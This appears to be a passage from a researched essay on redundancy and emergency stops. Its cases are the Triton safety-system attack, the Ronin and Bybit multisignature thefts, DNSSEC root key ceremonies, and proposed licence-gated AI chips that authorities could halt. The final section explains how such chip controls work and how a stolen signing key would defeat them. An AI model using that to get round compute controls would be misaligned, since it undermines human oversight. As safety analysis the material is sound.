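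The other authorities, however, could not have imposed that stop. A few browser makers did, each acting independently for its own users. They can also remove an authority without proving that anyone attacked it. *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (Chrome Root Program, 2026) announced restrictions on a second eMudhra root because the company had not given convincing evidence that the problem went no further. Like OpenAI's rule on alarms, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Chrome planned to keep accepting certificates under that root if the public logs had recorded them by 16 November 2026, and to reject any logged later. The logs allowed a narrower stop than the removal of DigiNotar, and existing sites had time to move.

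Browser makers also withdraw trust from authorities that have not failed. On 3 December 2026 Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting any authority with a common type of key called P-256, as part of the move to quantum-resistant encryption. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimates that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an affected authority. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, so most sites will switch at an ordinary renewal. Shorter certificate lifetimes have made it easier for a browser maker to change the rules for everyone.

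This concentration is probably worth its risk. In the example of 50 authorities with a 1% chance of capture each, adding a browser maker that is equally easy to capture raises the chance of at least one capture from 39.5% to 40.1%, but the browser maker can cut off any of the 50 within hours. These percentages do not measure the harm, though. An attacker who controlled Chrome's updates could add a false authority, block honest ones and suppress the correction for every Chrome user who received the update. Firefox and Safari users would still have their own lists, which is a good reason for more than one browser maker to have the power to stop an authority.

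## Triton: an attack on a safety shutdown system with three voting processors

When pressure is rising, a refinery can't wait for people to judge that something has failed, so it has a separate safety system that monitors the plant and shuts it down when readings become dangerous. In 2017, intruders used malicious software now known as Triton to take control of such a system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each of the plant's safety controllers had three processors that voted, but the intruders could reprogram all three from the same place.

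### How a safety system votes

The textbook chapter *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems* divides a safety system into sensors that detect a dangerous condition, a controller that decides when to shut down, and devices such as valves that carry out the decision. The controller is separate from the one that runs the plant day to day, and it can shut the plant down without human approval. A detailed 2019 account of the attack in E&E News compares the controller to a household circuit breaker.

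A safety system with only one channel (one path from measurement to decision) fails whenever that channel does. Designers therefore add channels and choose how many must call for a shutdown. Under one-out-of-two voting, either channel can stop the plant, while under two-out-of-three, any two must agree. Suppose each channel independently has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of calling for a shutdown when nothing is wrong:

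| Voting rule | Missed shutdown | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The threshold arithmetic for captures also applies to faults. One-out-of-two is the best rule for catching emergencies, but it nearly doubles the false stops, which are expensive in a refinery and create hazards when it restarts. Two-out-of-three performs well at both catching emergencies and avoiding false stops, but it requires a third channel.

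Two-out-of-three voting doesn't rule out false stops. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine with this protection that shut down after one controller failed. The logs showed fire, gas and emergency-button signals all at once, but there was no emergency.

The Saudi plant used the Tricon, a two-out-of-three controller from the French company Schneider Electric. Control Global's *Invensys' Triconex Controller Is Approved for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* reports that the US nuclear regulator had approved version 10 of the Tricon for safety work in nuclear plants, and credits the design with removing single points of failure. That credit is fair for component failures. The *Tricon v10 Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* assumes that components such as power supplies, cables and processors fail in credible ways, then works out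 how each failure would affect the system. An intruder who rewrites the controller's program poses a different problem, because every component may still be working.

### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

The plant, on the Red Sea coast, belonged to Petro Rabigh, a joint venture of Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reports that the intruders had got past a poorly configured firewall and into the company's office network by May 2017. By the end of that month they had reached an engineering workstation in the plant's control network, and from there they gained access to the safety controllers.

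In early June, one safety controller shut down unexpectedly and halted the refinery for a week. Nobody recognised this as an attack, and the people involved disagree about why. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later shutdown, blamed Schneider for treating the first as a mechanical failure, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). Schneider replied that its customer had removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that their memory was cleared when they lost power. The laboratory found nothing wrong and returned them.

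Schneider's account explains why the laboratory could not find the malware, but it also makes the restart harder to defend. A safety controller had stopped a refinery, and tests had found neither a dangerous condition in the plant nor a fault in the controller. Those results should have raised the question of tampering, but the refinery restarted and the intruders had two more months in the network.

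At 7:43 pm on Friday 4 August, six controllers began a safety shutdown. The engineers on the weekend shift saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time Petro Rabigh suspected an attack, and found unexpected traffic between its office network and the plant's workstations. Saudi Aramco sent a team that included Gutmanis. At first the team could not rule out a malicious insider, but it soon found the files that made up Triton, along with a lot of other malware. Petro Rabigh then hired FireEye, an American security company, to take over the investigation.

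The intruders stayed after they were discovered, deleting files from the workstations and finding ways around the company's new login checks. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that they later got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

The second outage lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at $938,000, which is hard to believe for a complete shutdown of the facility, because E&E News reports that the company's annual sales are more than $9 billion, or about $1 million an hour. Either most of the complex kept running, as the E&E account of a partial shutdown suggests, or the loss was far larger.

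### Why the plant stopped

The three processors in a Tricon are supposed to run the same program. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* quotes FireEye's finding that the controllers shut the plant down when their redundant processors failed a check comparing their program code. Schneider's director of cybersecurity, Andrew Kling, called this a "mis-compare". The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in Triton itself.

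The comparison did more than the voting to save the plant, because a mismatch triggered a shutdown. A two-out-of-three vote is designed to keep a plant running by ignoring a processor that disagrees with the other two. Kling argued that without the shutdown, the malware could have stayed in the system for years.

FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the intruders had stopped the plant by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. A disabled safety system does no harm until something else goes wrong, but the intruders had also reached the systems that ran the plant, so they might have been able to cause an emergency themselves. Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide or an explosion. Neither shutdown injured anyone or damaged the plant.

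The intruders seem to have wanted to block a stop but caused two false stops instead. The June stop gave the company a chance to catch them, but engineers who see a false stop only as a nuisance will want to clear it and restart.

### American charges and sanctions

FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (October 2018) linked the intrusion with high confidence to TsNIIKhM, a Russian government research institute in Moscow. The evidence included an internet address registered to the institute. FireEye was less certain that the institute had written Triton, and acknowledged that it had no specific proof of this.

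The U.S. Department of the Treasury stated in *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022) that the institute built the tool. The department had sanctioned the institute in October 2020, and on 31 March 2022 it also sanctioned an employee, Evgeny Gladkikh, and two of the institute's leaders.

A week earlier, prosecutors had unsealed an indictment of Gladkikh. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists three charges, two of which concern damage to an energy facility. It alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal, and that in 2018 they tried and failed to break into an American company that owned similar refineries. No court has tested these allegations. Moscow has repeatedly denied such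 accusations, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

### One way into every processor

The six controllers had 18 processors, three in each. The processors in a controller ran the same software, and engineers changed that software through the same kind of workstation. An intruder who controlled the workstation could therefore send new instructions to all 18 without defeating each one separately.

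Each controller also had a physical key switch that allowed program changes only in certain positions. Dragos, another security company that studied the attack, reported that the switch at the plant was set to "program", and that the safety system was connected to the operations network against recommended practice. Turning the key to "run" and removing it would have made the attack much harder, because someone would have had to go to the cabinet. Turning the key to "program" was in effect a second approval that no one could give over a network, and the plant had left that approval permanently in place by keeping the switch in that position.

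Shared software is also a source of common-cause failure, and the US nuclear regulator warns that normal testing can miss the defects responsible (NRC, 2024). Safety engineers estimate this risk with the beta factor, the share of a channel's failures that affect all the channels at once.

If beta is 5% for the channels in the earlier table, each of which has a 1% chance of missing an emergency, the chance that a shared cause disables every channel is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. The remaining 0.95% is independent and adds a 0.03% chance of failure for a two-out-of-three system. The total is about 0.08%, compared with 0.03% when all failures were independent. A one-out-of-two system goes from 0.01% to about 0.06%, so it loses most of its advantage. A system with a beta of 5% can be at most 20 times as reliable as a single channel, however many channels it has.

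Engineers estimate beta, the share of failures that affect all channels at once, from accidents and design reviews, and the estimate is of little use for predicting what an intruder can do. If the intruder controls the engineering workstation, beta could be 100%, because the same access reaches every channel. If there is a 1% chance that such a person gets in and makes no mistakes, using three processors instead of one does not reduce that risk.

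### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Castro and Liskov's remedy is to run different software on each machine. This assumes that separate teams will make different mistakes, so a majority of the machines will still be right. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for part of a missile defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

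Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was sound, and common failures appeared across both universities, so neither a bad specification nor a shared teacher explains them. Difficult parts of a problem seem to mislead people in similar ways. Several students, for example, forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would always give the same result as comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the results differ.

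By their counts, a single program failed on average about 702 times in a million tests. If a group of three fails whenever at least two of its members fail, the average over every possible group is about 37 failures per million, compared with about one if the programs had failed independently. Voting still made the software roughly 19 times as reliable, compared with more than 600 times under independence. The groups behaved much like a system with a beta factor of 5%.

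Knight and Leveson were careful not to overstate this result. They had tested one fairly small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. They concluded only that engineers should not calculate the reliability of separate versions as if their failures were independent, not that separate versions were useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misstating what they had done.

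Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at the reliability the most critical systems need. A system that fails once per billion hours would need, on average, more than 100,000 years of running time to produce a single failure.

Cost also used to limit N-version programming, because five versions cost about five times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But programs written by one model may vary less than programs written by 27 students, for the reason He and Yu gave about approvers that share a model.

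### Faults and adversaries

In Knight and Leveson's million random tests, eight programs failed together only twice, but an attacker who knew one of those two inputs could use it every time. A low rate of shared failure therefore protects less well against a deliberate attack than against accidental failures.

Different software still makes an attack harder. Triton worked on one controller model and a narrow range of its software versions. A second safety system from another maker, with its own workstation and key, would have required separate malware and another break-in. If both systems shared a workstation, most of that benefit would be lost, even if their code were different.

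Comparing channels and stopping when they disagree is also worth copying, but only where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg and turned them red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a similar disagreement disconnected computer control of the wing flaps. The aircraft kept flying because the crew had backup procedures.

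The Tricon failed closed in this sense, since it shut the plant down when its own processors could not be trusted. It did not need a network connection to do so, because a safety controller's sensors and valves are on site, whereas OpenAI's engines have to contact Control Room to check whether a job may run. Plants can therefore isolate the safety system with little effect on its main job, although this inconveniences engineers who want to monitor or reprogram it from their desks.

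Schneider at first stressed the plant's mistakes, which had left the system exposed. In December 2017 Kling said that Triton exploited no inherent vulnerability in the product, but the following month Schneider described a previously unknown flaw in the controller. In June 2018 it released a version that fixed the flaw.

The FBI mostly recommends restoring separation, and none of its advice requires a fourth processor. It calls for isolated networks for safety systems, engineering workstations that connect to nothing else, and equipment that lets data out of the safety system but not in. It also recommends an alarm whenever a controller's key is in the "program" position.

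Plants have been slower to act. The main international standard for these systems has required a security risk assessment since 2016, the year before the attack, but Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* finds that companies commonly leave the assessment to their IT staff instead of treating it as part of safety. In March 2022, almost four years after Schneider's fix, the FBI warned that some plants were still using the vulnerable versions.

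## Group approval: the Ronin and Bybit thefts and the DNS root key

The safety processors at Petro Rabigh voted, but they all took their program from one workstation. Two very large cryptocurrency thefts exposed a similar weakness in groups of signers. Thieves took almost $620 million in March 2022 from the Ronin network, which required five of nine approvals, and about $1.5 billion in February 2025 from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet also required several signatures. By contrast, a group of custodians has guarded the root key of the internet's domain name system since 2010 without any known misuse.

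The cryptocurrency groups approved payments, so a forged approval there is like a forged permission for an AI system to run. A payment made on a forged approval usually cannot be reversed.

### Counting keys and counting owners

In a multi-signature scheme, each approver has a separate key, and a program checks that a request has enough valid signatures. In a threshold signature scheme, the approvers use shares of a single key to make one joint signature. A joint signature normally looks the same whoever took part, so thefts are easier to investigate under a multi-signature scheme, where investigators can see which keys signed. Ronin's operators, for example, could match the signatures on the false withdrawals to five particular machines.

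Neither scheme can verify who controls a key. The nominal threshold is the number of approvals the rule requires. The effective threshold is the smallest number of organisations, devices or displays an attacker must capture to get those approvals. If one person keeps three keys to a three-of-five wallet in one desk drawer, the nominal threshold is three and the effective threshold is one.

### Ronin's five of nine

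The game company Sky Mavis built Ronin, a blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which held their deposits on the Ethereum blockchain and issued matching tokens on Ronin. Ronin had nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions, and the bridge paid out a withdrawal if five of them signed it.

On 23 March 2022, a thief used five validators' keys to forge two withdrawals, taking 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis ran four of these validators, and Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, ran the fifth. In November 2021, when heavy traffic was straining the network, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended the following month, but nobody withdrew the permission, so an intruder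 inside Sky Mavis could get Axie DAO's signature as well.

The intruder got into Sky Mavis by deceiving one employee with a targeted message, according to the company's post-mortem, Ronin's *Back to Building*.

The effective threshold follows from these facts. Sky Mavis held four keys and could use a fifth, so a thief had to capture only one organisation. Had Axie DAO withdrawn its permission on time, the thief would have needed two. The table assumes that the other five validators had separate owners, and that each organisation has an independent 10% chance of capture, as in the earlier examples:

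| Arrangement | Fewest organisations to capture | Chance of a forged withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine, nine separate owners | 5 | 0.09% |
| Five of nine, Sky Mavis holds four keys | 2 | 4.1% |
| Five of nine, Sky Mavis holds four and can use a fifth | 1 | 10% |
| Eight of nine, Sky Mavis holds four keys | 5 | 0.005% |

With the forgotten permission in place, Ronin's nine validators protected the money about as well as a single controller would have. But on these assumptions, giving one company four keys had the larger effect, multiplying the chance of forgery by about 46. The permission then multiplied it by less than two and a half.

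After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five of nine validators to eight. It had originally chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network and could not sign in time. Under the new rule, any two absent validators block every withdrawal. If each validator is independently out of service 5% of the time, withdrawals stop about 7% of the time, compared with almost never under the old rule. Because a bridge fails closed when too few signers are reachable, a higher threshold makes theft harder but also lets more ordinary faults halt legitimate withdrawals.

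The company blamed the small number of validators and set a target of 21 within three months, with more than 100 to follow. More validators help only if they have more owners. Sky Mavis would still control a 21-validator network that required eleven approvals if it ran ten of the validators and could sign for another.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and found out on 29 March when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. It paused the bridge that day and was ready to reopen it on 28 June, after repairs and audits. The redesigned bridge requires a person to approve very large withdrawals. Both false withdrawals in March were very large, so this rule might have done more to stop them than a few extra validators.

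The U.S. Treasury attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group, and called it the largest virtual currency heist to date. Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors and promised to repay its users.

### Bybit's shared display

Bybit's signers were genuine and used genuine keys. They controlled a "cold" wallet, which holds funds away from everyday trading, with multi-signature wallet software from Safe. On 21 February 2025, they thought they were approving a routine transfer to a "warm" wallet, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

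They were actually approving a change to the program that controlled the cold wallet. The new program gave the thieves control, so the multi-signature rule no longer protected the wallet. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that every signer used the same compromised Safe interface. It also cites blind signing as a cause, in which people approve a transaction without seeing its contents in a form they can understand.

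Investigators from the security firm Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's systems and found no compromise of Bybit's own, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Safe's preliminary report traced the breach to one developer's laptop, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. Because the signers relied on the same Safe interface, the thieves could defeat the group approval by compromising that interface, which they did through one laptop at Safe. Adding signers who used the same interface would not have made the theft harder.

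A shared display adds a risk that can be estimated with a simple example. Suppose a wallet requires three of five signers, and each signer and the shared display have a 10% chance of capture. The chance of a forged approval is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0086, or about 10.8%, compared with 0.86% if the display were perfectly safe. If each signer had a separate display with the same 10% chance of capture, the figure would be about 5.1%. This is still higher than 0.86% because an attacker could capture either the signer or the signer's display.

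Separate displays also let a signer who sees a strange request warn the others before they sign, an advantage this calculation leaves out. At Bybit, everyone saw the same false screen, so talking to one another could only have confirmed the mistake. A similar problem affected He and Yu's quorum of AI approvers.

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers whose activity it calls TraderTraitor. By the time the FBI published dozens of addresses and asked exchanges and other services to block transactions from them, the thieves had already converted some of the money into other currencies and spread it across thousands of addresses. The stop was federated, since each business decided for itself whether to comply.

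Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials. That makes another break-in harder, but if a customer's signers all rely on Safe's screens, an attacker who changes what those screens show can still deceive all of them. A signer can check the request on a separate device with software from another supplier. This is slower and less convenient, which is probably why people skip it for routine transfers.

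### Drift and Chainflip

A large theft in April 2026 worked differently, because the thieves collected approvals in advance for later use. Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had a five-member Security Council that could act with two approvals. The thieves tricked two members into signing transactions that handed over control of the platform. Solana transactions ordinarily expire after about 90 seconds, but Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that these used a feature that kept them valid indefinitely. According to Halborn (2026), the council had adopted the two-of-five rule a few days before the theft and removed the waiting period in which it could have spotted and reversed a bad decision. Once in control, the thieves made 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes. Drift put its losses at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes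 a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

Drift's effective threshold matched its nominal threshold of two, because the attackers had to deceive two people. But they could do so on different days, and neither member had to be willing to approve the change when it took effect. Approvals should expire for the same reason that permission to run a model should. Otherwise an attacker can collect them one at a time over months, and a member who becomes suspicious may not know there is anything to cancel.

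Even a very large group may have a low effective threshold. In November 2026, a thief used the signing key of Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, to take about $12 million. White explains in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that Chainflip splits this key among 150 validators and replaces it every three days. Any signature needs shares from 100 of them. Chainflip says it has found and fixed the way the key leaked but has not published the details. A shared cause, such as a flaw in the validators' common software, is a much better guess than 100 separate break-ins within three days.

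### The root key and its custodians

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, and a security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let resolvers check that an answer is genuine. Signatures at each level authenticate the keys of the level below, starting from one root key that resolvers already trust. Someone who controlled that key and could intercept a resolver's traffic could make false answers look genuine for any name.

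ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through its affiliate PTI, which runs the IANA service. The key is kept inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that make signatures without revealing the key. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven cryptographic officers to activate such a device. Unlike Ronin's rule, which set only a number of keys, the policy also requires the officers to come from separate organisations. None of these may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that publishes the root zone (the list at the top of the naming system).

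ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (2021) lists 21 custodians. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven each for the sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has a spare hardware module, and either site can take over if the other is unavailable. The other seven custodians keep smartcards that can decrypt a backup of the root key after a catastrophe.

Each officer keeps a metal key to a safe-deposit box at the site, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. The box contains the smartcard that helps activate the module. Officers carry no part of the root key, so a thief who robbed one would get a metal key that is useful only inside a guarded building.

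Officers use their keys at ceremonies, usually four times a year, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* and *Root KSK Ceremonies*. They watch the staff follow a published script, then tell the wider internet community whether the staff conducted the ceremony properly. Anyone can watch a live stream. In a typical ceremony, the root key signs a set of working keys for a three-month period, and those keys sign the root zone from day to day.

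The effective threshold is harder to state than at Ronin. Three conspiring officers would still have to get past the site's staff and locks. But the staff already control the building and could drill open the safe-deposit boxes, so the officers' metal keys alone could not keep out a determined ICANN. The officers' presence mainly makes misuse hard to hide.

The quorum also does not guard the working keys, which Verisign uses without gathering the officers each time. Someone who only wanted to forge root records for a few weeks could try to steal one. The ceremonies limit how long a stolen key would stay useful, because the permission behind each working key expires.

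The root key's clean record is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because fewer criminals have reason to attack the key than a cryptocurrency wallet. A thief who steals a wallet gets money immediately, while someone who forges a DNS answer usually also has to get past a website's certificate to fool a browser. Nobody knows how the ceremonies would hold up against an attack that took as much effort as the Bybit theft.

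### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key signing ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance could not open a safe that held equipment they needed. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) postponed the ceremony and considered moving it to the complete replica site in Virginia. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the fault did not endanger the safe's contents.

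The manufacturer's remedy was to drill the lock. A locksmith began on Friday morning, expecting to take a few hours, but the job took two days, according to a participant's account in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). Davies announced on Saturday that the safe was open, and the ceremony took place that evening, three days late. The delay did no harm because the ceremony was preparing signatures for April to June, which weren't needed for about six more weeks.

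The pandemic was a bigger test because it kept the officers themselves away. The Register (2020) pointed out that they would have to keep their distance from one another inside a metal cage even if they could fly in. The signatures made in February would last until the end of June, according to InfoQ (2020), so IANA had some time to choose among unattractive options, such as borrowing the officers' keys or drilling into their boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a public mailing list that using the credentials without their custodians would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

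Four custodians sent their metal keys to IANA staff, who acted as their surrogates at a reduced ceremony in California on 23 April, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The threshold was still nominally three, but one organisation now held enough keys to meet it, just as Sky Mavis could supply five signatures. However, IANA announced the arrangement in advance and the custodians chose to take part, whereas Sky Mavis still had its extra permission after the need for it had ended.

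Myasoedov's objection was sound, but refusing any exception could have been worse. If the signatures had expired, resolvers that check them would have rejected answers from the root, and their users would have lost access to much of the internet. A quorum needs a recovery plan in case its members cannot meet, although this carries the same risk as an emergency bypass in Control Room. IANA did well to keep its bypass narrow and public.

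### The key change of October 2026

ICANN replaced the root key for the second time on 11 October 2026. It had hoped to do so in 2021, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, the Finnish network operators' group. ICANN generated a new key in 2023, then abandoned it because the hardware modules were reaching the end of their supported life. The key now in use was created at a ceremony in April 2024, almost two and a half years before it was first used.

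Most of that time went into making sure resolvers around the world had the new key. The old key signed an announcement of the new one in January 2025, and resolvers that update automatically had to observe it for 30 days before trusting it. ICANN found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status were ready, but those that don't report may include the most neglected ones. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, warned that software with its own DNS settings, including some written by AI, might miss the change. A resolver that checks signatures but has only the old key fails closed, and its users can no longer look up names.

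The change went ahead as planned, although ICANN was still assessing reports of affected systems four days later, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The old key remains a valid trust anchor, and ICANN plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027.

This gradual process would be a poor response to a stolen root key. It includes thirty days of observation, whereas Google blocked eMudhra's weak keys in Chrome in 100 minutes. Software suppliers can also distribute a new root key in their own updates, as IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains, but some suppliers are slower than others and some owners never install updates. ICANN's heavy precautions against theft make sense partly because recovery would be slow.

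### Delay as the price of a quorum

A ceremony suits the root key because ICANN knows months in advance when it will need the key and what the key will sign. A delay of a few days does almost no harm if the previous signatures are still valid, but signing the wrong thing could undermine trust in the entire naming system. That risk justifies flying several people across the world, even though they spend most of the day on routine checks such as hearing serial numbers read aloud.

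An emergency stop has the opposite features. Nobody knows when it will be necessary, and the harm grows while people wait. Even a remote vote can be too slow, because it depends on how many people answer. Suppose five people can approve a stop, and each has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes during working hours but only a 20% chance at night:

| Approvals needed | Enough answer during working hours | Enough answer at night |
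|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 67% |
| Two of five | 99% | 26% |
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

A rule that requires three of five people to approve an action works well during the afternoon but usually fails in the middle of the night. Intruders can choose when to attack, and the Hugging Face break-in happened mostly over a weekend. At Drift, a council that took ten minutes to gather would have had only two minutes left to save anything.

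An organisation can improve these odds by putting people on call, but it can also hold the vote before any emergency. The root key's custodians meet in advance to authorise working keys, which then operate without them for three months. A shutdown quorum could likewise meet every few months to decide who may stop which systems, then let any one of those people act alone. Each authorisation would need an expiry date, and someone would have to check that a member who left in December could no longer use it in March.

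## Proposed licences for AI chips: one key or several

Some researchers want AI chips to work only while they hold a valid licence, a signed digital message that expires unless it is renewed. Whoever signed the licences could halt chips anywhere by refusing to renew them, including stolen chips that nobody could find. The idea is still a proposal, so there are no break-ins to study, but its designers have explained who might hold the signing keys and what could go wrong with them.

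The proposal is usually traced to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes a security module on each data-centre AI chip that would check for a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Makers of paid software already use product licences in much the same way. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce American export controls. A chip smuggled into China would stop working when its licence ran out. CNAS also thought the licences could later be used to enforce international agreements on AI.

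### How a chip would check its licence

The clearest account of the cycle comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*:

1. When someone switches the chip on, its usage allowance is zero and its essential functions are blocked.
2. A security circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority uses its private key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
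4. The circuit checks the signature with the matching public key and adds to the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks the essential functions again.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The chip stores only the public key, so it contains no secret that would let its owner sign new licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for a milder outcome, in which a chip with an expired licence runs at reduced capacity.

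Petrie chose permissions over stop orders because no order can reliably reach a chip that is offline in an unknown location. The owner also controls what information reaches the chip and could block the order.

Refusing to renew licences would take effect much more slowly than a stop through OpenAI's Control Room. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators who lose contact with the authority have time to restore it, if necessary by carrying storage devices back and forth. If licences lasted a week and chips renewed them at different times, a refusal would stop about half the chips within three and a half days and the rest within a week. That would have been far too slow for the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but it would be fast enough for a warehouse of smuggled chips or a company that ignores an order to stop a long training run.

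### Many locks and one key

Petrie would put thousands of these security circuits in each chip, each controlling a small but essential function such as routing data. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to overcome most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie also recommends using several different circuit designs, so that one flaw does not disable them all.

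However, all the circuits take their licences from the same authority, much as the safety processors at Petro Rabigh took their programs from the same kind of workstation. Someone who stole the authority's private key could issue unlimited valid licences, no matter how many circuits checked them.

Recovery would also be harder than it was for Microsoft, which replaced its stolen signing key within days. Petrie's design builds the public key permanently into the chip so that no one can change it by accident or on purpose. Chips already in use would therefore keep accepting the thief's licences. Petrie proposes giving each batch of chips a different key, which would confine the damage to one batch, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key.

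The authority could also lose its keys. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie calls for encrypted backups in several places, though each complete backup is another copy that could be stolen. Splitting the key into shares, as in a threshold signature scheme, avoids much of this problem.

The number of signatures required makes group approval more difficult. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 circuits each, and two licences per circuit per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. People can't approve each one at a ceremony like those for the internet's root key, so software would have to sign them automatically. DigiNotar's intruder exploited that arrangement. A chip-licensing quorum would therefore need several separately run signing services, each checking independently whether a chip should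 have a licence. If they all relied on one list of approved chips, an attacker who altered the list would get every signature.

### Who would sign

The most detailed discussion of who would sign the licences is in a three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor could require a licence for all use of the chip or only for certain activities, such as very large training runs. The licences could come from one government or from any of several, or they could require signatures from all or a majority of a group.

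The table compares these options, using five governments as an example. "Stop" means that a chip stops when its current licence runs out.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the chips | Who can keep them running | Effect of one stolen key | Effect of one absent signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One licensing body | That body | That body | The thief can license every chip | Every chip stops |
| Each country licenses its own chips | Each government, for its own country | Each government, for its own country | The thief can license one country's chips | One country's chips stop |
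| Any one of five governments | All five together | Any one | The thief can license every chip | None |
| Three of five | Any three | Any three | None, unless the thief gets two more | None |
| All five | Any one | All five together | None, unless the thief gets the other four | Every chip stops |

Suppose each signer has the same 10% chance of capture as in the earlier examples, and a 20% chance of failing to sign when licences are due because of a fault or a political dispute. With one licensing body, the chance of forged licences is then 10% and the chance of a general halt is 20%. If any one of five governments can sign alone, the chance of a halt falls to 0.03%, but the chance of forgery rises to 41%. If all five must sign, the chance of forgery is only 0.001%, but the chance of a halt is 67%. If any three of the five are enough, the chance of forgery is 0.86% and the chance of a halt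 is 5.8%.

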